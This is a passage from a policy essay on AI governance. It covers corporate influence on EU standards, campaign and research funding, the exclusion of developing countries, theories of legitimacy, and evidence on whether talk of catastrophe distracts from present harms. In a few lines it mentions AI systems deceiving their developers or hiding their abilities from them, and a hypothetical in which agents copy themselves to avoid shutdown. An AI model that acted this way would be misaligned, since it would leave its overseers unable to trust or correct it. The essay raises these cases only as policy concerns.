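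The committee does not publish its membership. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 members, mostly by searching LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, may have overestimated business's share of the committee because it looked for members on LinkedIn. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their seats, so they may be easier to find there than trade union officials. The Commission said more than 200 experts were involved. If there were 200 and none of the unidentified members came from business, companies and consultancies would have had 39% of the seats instead of 55%.

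That is unlikely, because the European Commission accepts that industry supplies most participants. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission defended this as normal for highly technical standards and said that civil society was better represented than in standards for other safety laws.

Large companies can also influence the votes on draft standards. National delegations cast these votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". The accredited organisations for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses have no vote.

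The clearest case of attempted influence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Large American technology companies pushed a European committee to adopt it for the AI Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cited an anonymous committee member. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, had edited the international text and was also the European committee's editor for this work. The Commission confirmed that the standard was a poor fit, because it deals with risks to an organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition of risk, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profits.

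After a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year, the committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The companies' supporters thus shaped the committee's agenda for a year but could not get the text adopted unchanged. The European Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry into the Commission's handling of the standards, following a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory.

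General-purpose models fall under a separate code of practice, which companies may choose to sign. Developers of these models attended workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, and other stakeholders did not. Birhane and colleagues say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Yet the final code of July 2025 requires signatories to assess the risks of loss of control and of chemical and biological weapons. The safety researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. Companies may have reduced their duties overall, while safety researchers preserved the duties they cared about most. People who work on discrimination could reasonably conclude that both groups had better access to the drafting process than they did.

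### Campaign money

American law lets companies and individuals give unlimited sums to "super PACs", which campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee.

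On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The early commitments from both sides suggest that opponents of strict rules started with several times as much money as supporters, though they are not totals for the 2026 congressional elections.

A group that funds campaigns can affect the agenda before it spends anything. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a senator then quietly drops a bill, there is no vote to study. Bachrach and Baratz described this kind of power, which keeps issues from coming to a vote.

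Election results are poor evidence of such influence, because donors often back candidates who would have won anyway. Researchers would learn more by comparing the bills that members of Congress sponsored before and after a group spent money in their districts, and by comparing those members with colleagues from districts where it spent nothing.

### Research funding

Companies can influence policy research without telling anyone what to write. One expert interviewed explained that they can support people who already agree with them, so they don't need to change anyone's mind. These researchers remain honest, but their side of the argument gets more reports, conferences and staff.

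*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) is a report written for a Montreal research centre on how to make countries' AI rules and standards compatible. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the report, along with webinars and opinion articles. Two Microsoft employees sat on the report's advisory group, including Janczarski, the editor of the disputed ISO standard. The authors state that they have no conflicts of interest and that the report does not necessarily reflect Google.org's views.

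There is no sign that Google altered the conclusions, and many people who take no money from technology companies also want compatible rules. Google's funding has more influence on which topics are studied. Compatible rules would save Google money in every country where it operates, so it has a good reason to pay for research on them. Researchers who wanted to study whether to stop training more powerful models would have to find another sponsor.

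### People who move between companies and government

Cédric O was France's digital minister until 2022 and then became an adviser and shareholder at Mistral, the French AI company. He lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. In Washington, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Wei and colleagues report that Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, held in 2023.

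Both cases are good evidence of access. The second seat might have come from the aide's contacts or from Microsoft's importance in AI, and nobody has shown that it changed what senators did. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024, but several expected more of them once regulators had detailed rules to interpret. A company whose profits depended on a rule would value someone who had helped write it.

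Companies also help pay for people who work inside government. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were funding AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Legislators gain technical staff they could not otherwise afford. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra expertise sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This might be because experts spot unworkable ideas or because they share the industry's assumptions.

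### Who pays for AI safety policy

Philanthropists have used the same method to promote work on AI safety. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship programme. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on long-term catastrophic risks rather than on rules that would restrain companies immediately. Two months later, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had helped shape President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy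 that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

Horizon says it is nonpartisan and that its fellows' work is directed by the offices that host them. RAND confirmed that its staff had given technical advice on the order and defended its research as independent. These replies deserve the same treatment as the statement from the researchers Google.org paid. A fellow who already believes that AI could cause a catastrophe can raise that concern without being told to.

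The fellowships prove access to government offices. RAND's part in the executive order is also fair evidence of influence, since its staff contributed to the document, though only the earlier drafts could show how much they changed. A useful test of the fellows' influence would be to compare how often their offices took up catastrophic risk after they arrived with how often similar offices without fellows did. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because an office already worried about AI is more likely to ask for a fellow.

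Capture is harder to prove. Wei and colleagues use a definition that covers only industry, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reasonably points out that many other interests could capture a regulator too. A foundation has no product to sell, which removes the usual motive. Open Philanthropy still has ties to industry, however. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, went to work at Anthropic in 2025. A donor with no financial interest can also be wrong about what the public needs.

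The R Street Institute explains how moral and commercial motives can combine, using the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In AI, a safety group could sincerely support an expensive licensing system that also protected the largest developers from competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues, however, that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

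Any influence safety funders had in 2023 did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the American government then refused for a time to discuss AI safety at all. Donors who had captured the executive branch would probably have kept more of their influence.

The research on capture also comes from people in this network. Kevin Wei was a fellow at RAND when the interview study appeared. This affiliation may have affected which experts were easiest to reach, since Wei and colleagues found some of them through people they knew. It is not a reason to dismiss the interviews, which they describe in detail.

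### Why governments still need developers

Rules written without drawing on what developers know would often fail. Suppose a legislature required companies to be able to shut down any AI agent within a minute. The drafters would need to know where agents run, whether they can start copies of themselves, and how shutting one down would affect a hospital that depended on it. Companies hold much of that knowledge, and some of it is only months old. Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

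Governments also have trouble hiring their own experts. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, notes that private companies pay specialists more than regulators can. He accepts that some risks may be foreseeable only to people close to frontier development, but warns against letting companies become the only judges of what regulators know.

The need for expertise justifies consulting developers but not letting them decide. An engineer from OpenAI can explain how a test works without having a vote on the score a model must reach. The dispute over the ISO standard shows the danger of letting developers decide, because the companies that knew most about AI management favoured a text whose definition of risk did not fit the law.

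Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, independent research funding, stricter transparency rules and better access for civil society. Training and hiring experts will take years. Publishing who sits on a standards committee, and who pays for each fellow in a legislator's office, would be much quicker and would make claims of undue influence easier to check.

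## Who is left out, and does that make an agenda illegitimate?

Most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in the main AI agreements that governments made outside the United Nations before mid-2024. More have joined such agreements since, but often by supporting a text that others had written. Leaving countries out does not make every such agenda illegitimate, because anyone may publish priorities and argue for them. But a group that wants its priorities to become rules for everyone needs a better claim to authority, and the people who would live under those rules may reasonably ask what that claim is.

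### Countries outside the agreements

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report by the UN's AI Advisory Body, examined a sample of seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none.

Draft slides from the UN's AI Advisory Body list the seven initiatives in the sample: the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley declaration, and the Seoul declaration. A country counted as a party only if its own government had endorsed the text, so belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough.

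| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the US | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The seven countries with a perfect score are the members of the G7, partly because the sample included the G7's own process, which no other country could be party to. The figure of 118 is better evidence of exclusion, but the sample left out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) omitted this qualification and described the 118 countries as party to no significant international initiative, which is true only if the UN texts are not counted as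 significant.

Exclusion seems to have affected what the agreements covered. The Advisory Body noted that the major initiatives rarely dealt with issues that some regions consider priorities: access to computing power, capacity-building, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict.

The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is an example of an agenda written by other people. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy as sorting risks into four groups: environmental damage, problems within AI systems such as bias, structural effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. The paper links the emphasis on the environment to the continent's experience of pollution from mining and oil, much of it by foreign companies.

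The 2024 count is out of date. Countries outside the G7 can join a Friends Group that supports the Hiroshima Process. By October 2025, 57 countries and one region had joined, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) lists 66 members in March 2026.

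The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 initially had the support of 88 countries and international organisations, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala soon joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

If these two texts were included in a new count, the number of countries left out entirely would almost certainly fall below 118, but the count would not show how many countries had influenced a text before signing it. Okolo and Raji also stress that governments outside the West often face pressure to adapt to European rules whether or not they helped write them. At a Security Council session in September, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected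 to treating developing countries as "mere recipients of standards and norms" that others had shaped, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

### Civil society at the summits and in Geneva

The consultations before the AI Dialogue included civil society and a broader range of countries than had usually shaped discussions of AI governance. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other sector. The African and Asia-Pacific groups make up 56% of the UN's members, but Africa and Asia have about three quarters of the world's people, so the submissions matched the distribution of states better than that of people.

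Governments have gradually let more outsiders into the AI summits without giving them much say in decisions. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that few civil society groups got into the Bletchley summit. Paris had a steering committee and working groups with outside members, but restricted access to the main summit. New Delhi put civil society sessions on the official programme and opened the summit to the public, but kept civil society out on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended.

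Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society to speak but rarely let it help set the agenda. They largely blame the lack of a permanent secretariat. Each host invents its own procedure, often late, so a small organisation cannot plan its budget or its arguments for the next summit. They organised a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people, so they are well informed, but they also have an interest in groups like theirs gaining a larger role.

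### Where safety researchers work

Safety researchers say that advanced AI could harm everyone, but their appeals come from relatively few countries. About 100 people from 11 countries took part in the conference behind the first *Singapore Consensus*. The UN's scientific panel has only 40 members, but they must come from at least 20 countries because no more than two may share a nationality.

Surveys have a similar bias. Okolo and Raji point out that most countries outside the West have little presence at the leading AI conferences. AI Impacts found its respondents through publications at six such conferences, so its figures on extinction risk mostly reflect the views of people in countries with strong AI research. Lists of employers can also mislead, because an estimated 42% of top AI researchers move abroad. A Nigerian who works in California, for example, may be listed as an American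 academic.

China is well represented in some of this work. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) had one lead from Beijing and one from Cambridge, but most of the contributing organisations were Chinese companies, universities and institutes. Contributors also came from Brazil, Sri Lanka, Russia, Germany and Britain. The report calls for a global system centred on the UN, which would give smaller states a formal role they did not have in writing the proposal.

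The appeal for red lines had a broader group of supporters. Maria Ressa, who announced it, is from the Philippines, and former presidents of Colombia and Ireland signed it. But nobody had chosen the signatories to speak for their countries.

The gap exists partly because officials elsewhere have little time for the subject. Bąk and colleagues write that policymakers in their region, Southeast Asia, are so busy keeping up with foreign technology that they have hardly begun to discuss catastrophic risk. Bąk and colleagues want the AI Dialogue to set up a permanent workstream on this risk, with members from every region and a mandate to commission independent technical assessments. Governments and researchers from developing countries could then help define the risks instead of adopting frontier companies' definitions.

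### What legitimacy requires

A body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to set rules or priorities for others, and sociological legitimacy if people believe it has that right. A government may trust a group of famous scientists who have no authority over it, or reject a UN panel that it allowed the General Assembly to create.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing mainly about the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people affected by a decision, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, accountable and competent. For a rule on reporting AI incidents, input legitimacy would depend on whether Kenya could propose changes, throughput legitimacy on whether it received the draft in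 time and got an answer to its proposals, and output legitimacy on whether the finished rule prevented accidents.

Schmidt argued that strong results can make up for weak participation, and vice versa, but that an open and efficient process cannot make up for weakness in either. A secretive or corrupt process, however, can discredit both.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane set a standard of legitimacy for global institutions that does not require global democracy, which they considered out of reach for now. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must not commit serious injustices, must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and must roughly live up to its own stated goals and procedures. It must also publish enough information for outsiders to judge it, and let them challenge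 how it is held accountable.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, by Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, sets a more demanding standard for legitimate AI governance. They object that people often treat AI governance only as a way to get good outcomes and avoid bad ones. They argue that legitimacy also requires decision-making to be at least minimally democratic, and that much of global AI governance falls short of this.

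These standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same institution. Suppose a dozen democracies created an institute that tested frontier models well and published its results. Buchanan and Keohane could accept it as long as it did useful work that nobody else could do. Erman and Furendal would have reason to ask how much say the rest of the world had, especially if its tests began to determine which models other countries could buy.

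The second objection grows stronger as the institute gains power. An agenda is only the start of a decision, so it seems fair to ask least of a group that proposes a topic, more of one that can keep all other topics off the agenda, and most of one that writes binding rules.

### Must everyone affected have a voice?

The simplest argument for wider participation is known as the all-affected principle:

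1. People should have a say in decisions that could seriously affect them.
2. Decisions about advanced AI could seriously affect people in every country.
3. Whoever sets the agenda makes part of the decision, because governments do not regulate a problem that they never discuss.
4. People in every country should therefore have a say in the agenda for governing AI.

The second premise has wide support. A UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* warned that the impacts of AI "risk being imposed on most people" without their consent. Safety researchers have to accept it too. If an engineered pandemic could kill people in Lagos as easily as in London, people in Lagos have as much at stake in how governments try to prevent it.

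The first premise is more problematic. The philosopher Robert Goodin showed that the principle is hard to apply consistently without giving nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. An interest rate decision in Washington affects borrowers in Brazil, but few people think Brazilians should vote on it.

Defenders can answer that people can have a say without having a vote, and that their say can grow with what they stand to lose. Someone whose electricity bill might rise slightly because of a foreign data centre could have a right to object in writing, while someone who might die because of a foreign company's decision has a much stronger claim. This does not settle exactly how much say each person gets, but it makes the principle most convincing for catastrophic risks, where everyone could lose everything.

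Giving every government a seat also gives people only an indirect voice. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement at the AI Dialogue. Uruguay, whose delegate had spoken for the bloc at the UN in February, called in its own statement for AI grounded in international human rights law. The bloc's statement alone would not have shown that any of its members cared about human rights.

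*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) argues that developing countries differ greatly in what they can do with AI, and that the Pacific and Caribbean island states form a group of their own. An official from India or Brazil can't simply speak for those states' interests. Wider membership therefore improves an agenda's claim to represent the world, but it doesn't guarantee that each government will represent the views of its people or its allies.

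### May a capable few act first?

Small groups of states or experts often defend themselves by pointing to the danger of delay:

1. Some AI systems may soon cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Nearly 200 governments are unlikely to agree on effective rules in time.
3. A few capable states or experts could reduce the danger sooner.
4. Those who can prevent irreversible harm to everyone need not wait for everyone's agreement.
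5. A capable few may therefore act first.

The UN's AI Advisory Body called selective membership "understandable at an early stage", while governments are still experimenting, but argued that global representation becomes more important as governance matures.

Critics doubt that the early stage will end. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament, while the others promised not to acquire any. More than half a century later, the five still have their weapons. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, supported a slower pace for frontier AI in September 2026 but warned that it must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

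The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a more encouraging precedent. About two dozen governments signed it in 1987, and every UN member has since joined. The small group that began it changed the terms to give others a reason to join, with ten extra years for developing countries to comply and later a fund to help them do it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history and an example of how fast governments can sometimes act.

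These precedents suggest that legitimacy depends mostly on the type of action. Britain does not need Bolivia's permission to stop a British company from releasing a dangerous model. Cutting Bolivia off from advanced chips for the sake of safety would need much more justification, because Bolivians would bear a burden they had no chance to refuse. An agreement among a few states is also easier to defend if others can join on equal terms and propose changes, and if it expires unless the members renew it.

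The third premise is currently the weakest. The states most willing to control frontier models, a coalition led by Norway and Finland, do not include the United States and China, which are the most able to do so. The Advisory Body said that red lines would be enforceable only with global support and monitoring. If only a few countries banned a dangerous practice, a developer could move to one that had not. The argument therefore justifies a small group of states in starting without the others, but they are very unlikely to succeed alone.

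The question is easier for scientists because they have no power to act first in the sense that matters here. They can warn people, which doesn't require permission from the rest of the world.

### Does knowledge earn companies a seat?

Companies and some governments argue that companies must help shape the agenda because of what they know:

1. Good rules for AI depend on detailed knowledge of AI systems.
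2. Companies hold much of this knowledge, and sometimes nobody else does.
3. People who hold knowledge that a decision depends on should take part in the decision.
4. Companies should therefore take part in deciding what governments do about AI.

The first two premises are sound, but "take part" in the third can mean either giving evidence or making the decision. Officials can consult companies without letting them choose the topics, just as a court can hear from a drug company's chemists without putting them on the jury.

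The argument that knowledge earns a seat would also admit many other people. Bąk and colleagues want governments to treat the experience of people harmed by AI as a form of expertise. Workers whose jobs AI is changing, women targeted by AI-enabled abuse and researchers who work in local languages know about failures that a developer may never see.

A more realistic argument for giving the companies a seat is their power. Chesterman points out that a few private companies decide which frontier systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release them. Governments that ignored these companies might produce an agenda that nobody carried out.

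That is a good reason to negotiate with companies, but it doesn't give them a right to set priorities. A country may have to negotiate with a neighbour that controls its water supply, but that doesn't entitle the neighbour to write the country's laws. Chesterman also stresses that states keep considerable power over markets, infrastructure, key supplies and the companies themselves. Governments willing to use that power can therefore ask companies for information without offering them a say in the agenda.

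### Four agendas

#### The G7's Hiroshima Process

The G7 agreed its guiding principles and code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. Other countries could join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group from May 2024, after the main text was agreed. They joined to support what Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls the "spirit" of the process.

The code is easy to defend as advice from seven rich democracies to the companies that build advanced AI. It is voluntary, most of its intended readers work in G7 countries, and developers' reports give the public information it would otherwise lack. The code would probably meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy.

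The case for the code's legitimacy is weaker if governments call it a global standard because the Friends Group's 66 members support it. Joining the group doesn't show that a country helped write the code or would have written the same one. The G7 could strengthen its claim by letting the group propose changes and publishing its reasons for rejecting any of them.

#### The World Economic Forum and the UN

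As a private foundation, the World Economic Forum may invite whomever it likes and set its own topics. Its legitimacy comes into question when a public body lends it authority.

In June 2019 the UN and the Forum signed a strategic partnership at a meeting between António Guterres and Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder. The two organizations agreed to work together on the Sustainable Development Goals in six areas. One was digital cooperation, including dialogue and standards for digital governance.

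More than 400 civil society organisations and 40 international networks asked Guterres in an open letter to end the agreement. They feared it would give corporate leaders privileged access to the heads of UN departments and let them privately promote profitable solutions. Supporters of such partnerships can reply that the UN cannot reach its development goals without private money, and that the Forum received no vote in any UN body.

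The reply addresses formal power but not the complaint about access. If an executive privately persuades a UN official to put connectivity ahead of labour rights, trade unions cannot respond. The partnership's weakness is therefore mainly in throughput, the quality of its decision-making process. The UN could reduce this weakness by publishing meeting records and giving unions and campaign groups comparable access.

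It is much harder to say how much the partnership changed the UN's agenda. According to McNeil, the UN began to treat the spread of AI as inevitable in 2019, the year of the agreement, but the UN had its own reasons to promote digital development.

Trade offers a clearer example. In 2019, 76 of the World Trade Organization's 164 members used Davos to launch negotiations on electronic commerce. The online publication Bot Populi, which recalls the launch in a critique of the Forum, argues that the proposed rules on the free flow of data would make it harder for countries to tax and regulate large technology companies. The governments, not the Forum, decided to negotiate, but a private meeting gave them a prominent place to start without the other members.

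#### The AI Dialogue

The AI Dialogue has the best claim of the four to represent the world's governments. But before it began, civil society groups from the Global South denounced "the emerging AI order as lacking legitimacy", in the words of Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026). Their joint statement complained that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI systems, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

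Five civil society coalitions later judged the meeting itself more favourably. In a read-out that the Global Network Initiative published on 31 July 2026, they called it an important start and praised the co-chairs, but said it included too few women and Indigenous people and offered too few chances to talk directly with governments.

Their requests suggest what had gone wrong. They asked the UN to tell speakers clearly whether they were on the list, and to find a way to hear from people who could not travel or did not get a chance to speak. They also wanted help with visas, especially for people from developing countries, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to a panel. A participant who learns of a change the day before can still attend, but has little time to consult the people she is supposed to represent.

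Aneja and Gupta make the more basic criticism that the co-chairs gathered submissions from a wide range of people, but no formal path led from a submission to a decision. They also complain that the United States was absent or on the margins. It did send a White House adviser to Geneva, but their point holds to the extent that a universal meeting has little influence over frontier AI if the country with the most developers does not treat it as important.

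By Schmidt's standards, the AI Dialogue did well on input and less well on throughput. It is too early to judge its output, because the second meeting has yet to show whether the first led to anything. The five coalitions behind the read-out bring together many organisations, but nobody elected them, and they cannot prove that they speak for the women and Indigenous people who were missing.

#### A scientists' appeal for red lines

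The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has the narrowest formal mandate of the four, but it also needs less of a mandate than the others. Its signatories represented only themselves and left governments to write the limits, and governments could ignore the appeal without penalty.

Critics might still object that well-known scientists get attention that other people do not. A Nobel laureate can reach a minister, while a content moderator in Nairobi who has spent years reviewing harmful material probably can't. This is a fair complaint about whom governments listen to, but it isn't a reason for scientists to keep quiet. Governments can address it by listening to more people.

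Who is represented matters much more once somebody writes down specific limits. In their read-out, the civil society coalitions proposed bans or moratoria on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulative design. They proposed the same for AI systems that enable lethal force, that select targets without meaningful human control, or that substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 also named weapons of mass destruction, but otherwise focused on dangerous behaviour by AI systems themselves, such as deceiving their developers.

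Apart from anyone's right to take part, the scientists and the coalitions could each improve their list with the other group's knowledge. If the scientists drafted the treaty alone, it might not protect people living under mass surveillance, while the coalitions alone might overlook a system that hides its abilities from its developers.

### People who cannot take part

Online consultations cannot directly reach some of the people with the most at stake. According to Okolo and Raji, only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. The Global Network Initiative's read-out adds that people who are offline are largely missing from the data developers use to train AI. Officials can send interviewers to villages or pay local organisations to collect evidence, but whoever summarises what people said may change it.

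Future generations pose a harder problem because nobody can consult them. Safety researchers have a strong reason to mention them, since human extinction would prevent them from being born. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance also appeal to justice between generations in a statement where they call for AI development within the planet's limits. People not yet born would presumably want humanity to survive and the climate to stay habitable, but they cannot say how they would weigh one against the other.

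Public institutions can at least give future generations an advocate. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews how well public bodies consider the long term and makes recommendations that they must follow unless they have a good reason not to. Governments at the UN adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, together with the Global Digital Compact. Neither arrangement lets future generations dismiss a representative who misjudges their interests.

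For this reason, a claim to speak for future people should not let anyone overrule people who are alive today. It is a stronger argument for keeping options open. A government that delays a powerful AI system by a year can usually release it later, but one that allows people to lose control of AI may leave every later generation with no choice. Advocates for future people also need to count the harm done by delay, because someone who dies next year for lack of a medical breakthrough will not benefit from it the year after.

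### A seat without resources

Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* describes a participant from a digital rights organisation in Nepal who came to the AI Dialogue with support from a project that the Initiative runs with a research centre in Delhi. The project gave a hearing to someone who might not otherwise have attended. But when participation depends on outside funding, the funders help decide who takes part, and a group whose views they dislike may be left out.

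Governments face a similar problem even though the UN guarantees them seats. Suppose a small country has two diplomats in Geneva who also cover health, trade and refugees. They receive a 40-page proposal on testing frontier models a week before the vote, and nobody at home can assess it. They may abstain or follow a larger ally, but the official record will list their country as a participant either way.

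Bąk and colleagues warn that governments without their own experts may end up leaving their laws to foreign consultants or companies. A country in that position can speak at every meeting and still present somebody else's views. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) argues that access to AI without the ability to use it "does not amount to inclusion", and the same is true of access to a negotiation.

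Money for travel, translation and technical advice would help, as would longer deadlines, which cost almost nothing. Measuring participation differently would also help. Bąk and colleagues propose that reviewers check whether a group's knowledge affected the conclusions, not only whether officials consulted the group. An organiser could publish the main proposals from each region, say which ones changed the text and explain why the others did not. A rejected proposal would still count as participation if its supporters got a real answer.

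The 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact will be an early test. According to Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, officials may settle the review's scope before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027, in a procedural decision that few people are following. The scope will affect how much the review covers AI, data and connectivity. All 193 member states have a seat at the UN, but governments with only one official for all digital policy are the least likely to notice the decision in time.

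## Do these agendas compete with one another?

The agendas compete mostly for meeting time, money and trained people. Direct conflicts, in which one measure rules out another, are less common but important. A government cannot both let anyone download the most capable models and restrict access to their dangerous abilities. A pause in frontier development would delay benefits that poorer countries and many companies want.

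Two issues compete for attention if worrying about one makes people care less about the other. They compete for resources if a ministry can pay for only one programme, or a conference has only one free afternoon. Two measures can also be incompatible, meaning that a government could not carry out both even with more money or time.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics of catastrophic-risk research often say that it distracts from harm already happening. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this argument for the Global South. It accuses wealthy parties of trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring actual suffering, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models.

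Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

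The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on how people rated AI's immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Change from control group | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
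| 1 | AI's capability to cause the harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| 2 | Impact if it happened | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| 2 | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause the harm | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause the harm | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| 3 | Impact if it happened | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| 3 | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

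The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to support a stronger claim, that people who worry about one danger of AI usually worry about others too. The first experiment fits this claim, but in the third the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The evidence that concern about one danger doesn't distract people from others is therefore better than the evidence that it makes them more concerned about others.

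We can learn little about diplomats from these experiments. Someone answering a survey can give every risk the top score, but the AI Dialogue can't spend the same hour on two topics. Reading five headlines is also very different from receiving years of briefings and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

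A few institutions did narrow their work. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias when it dropped "safety" from its name, and the *International AI Safety Report* left out bias and privacy in 2026 to concentrate on frontier risks. These cases don't prove that present harms lost attention overall, because other bodies may have taken over the work. To find out, researchers would have to count staff, spending and meeting hours across many institutions, before and after concern about catastrophe rose.

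### What the public puts first

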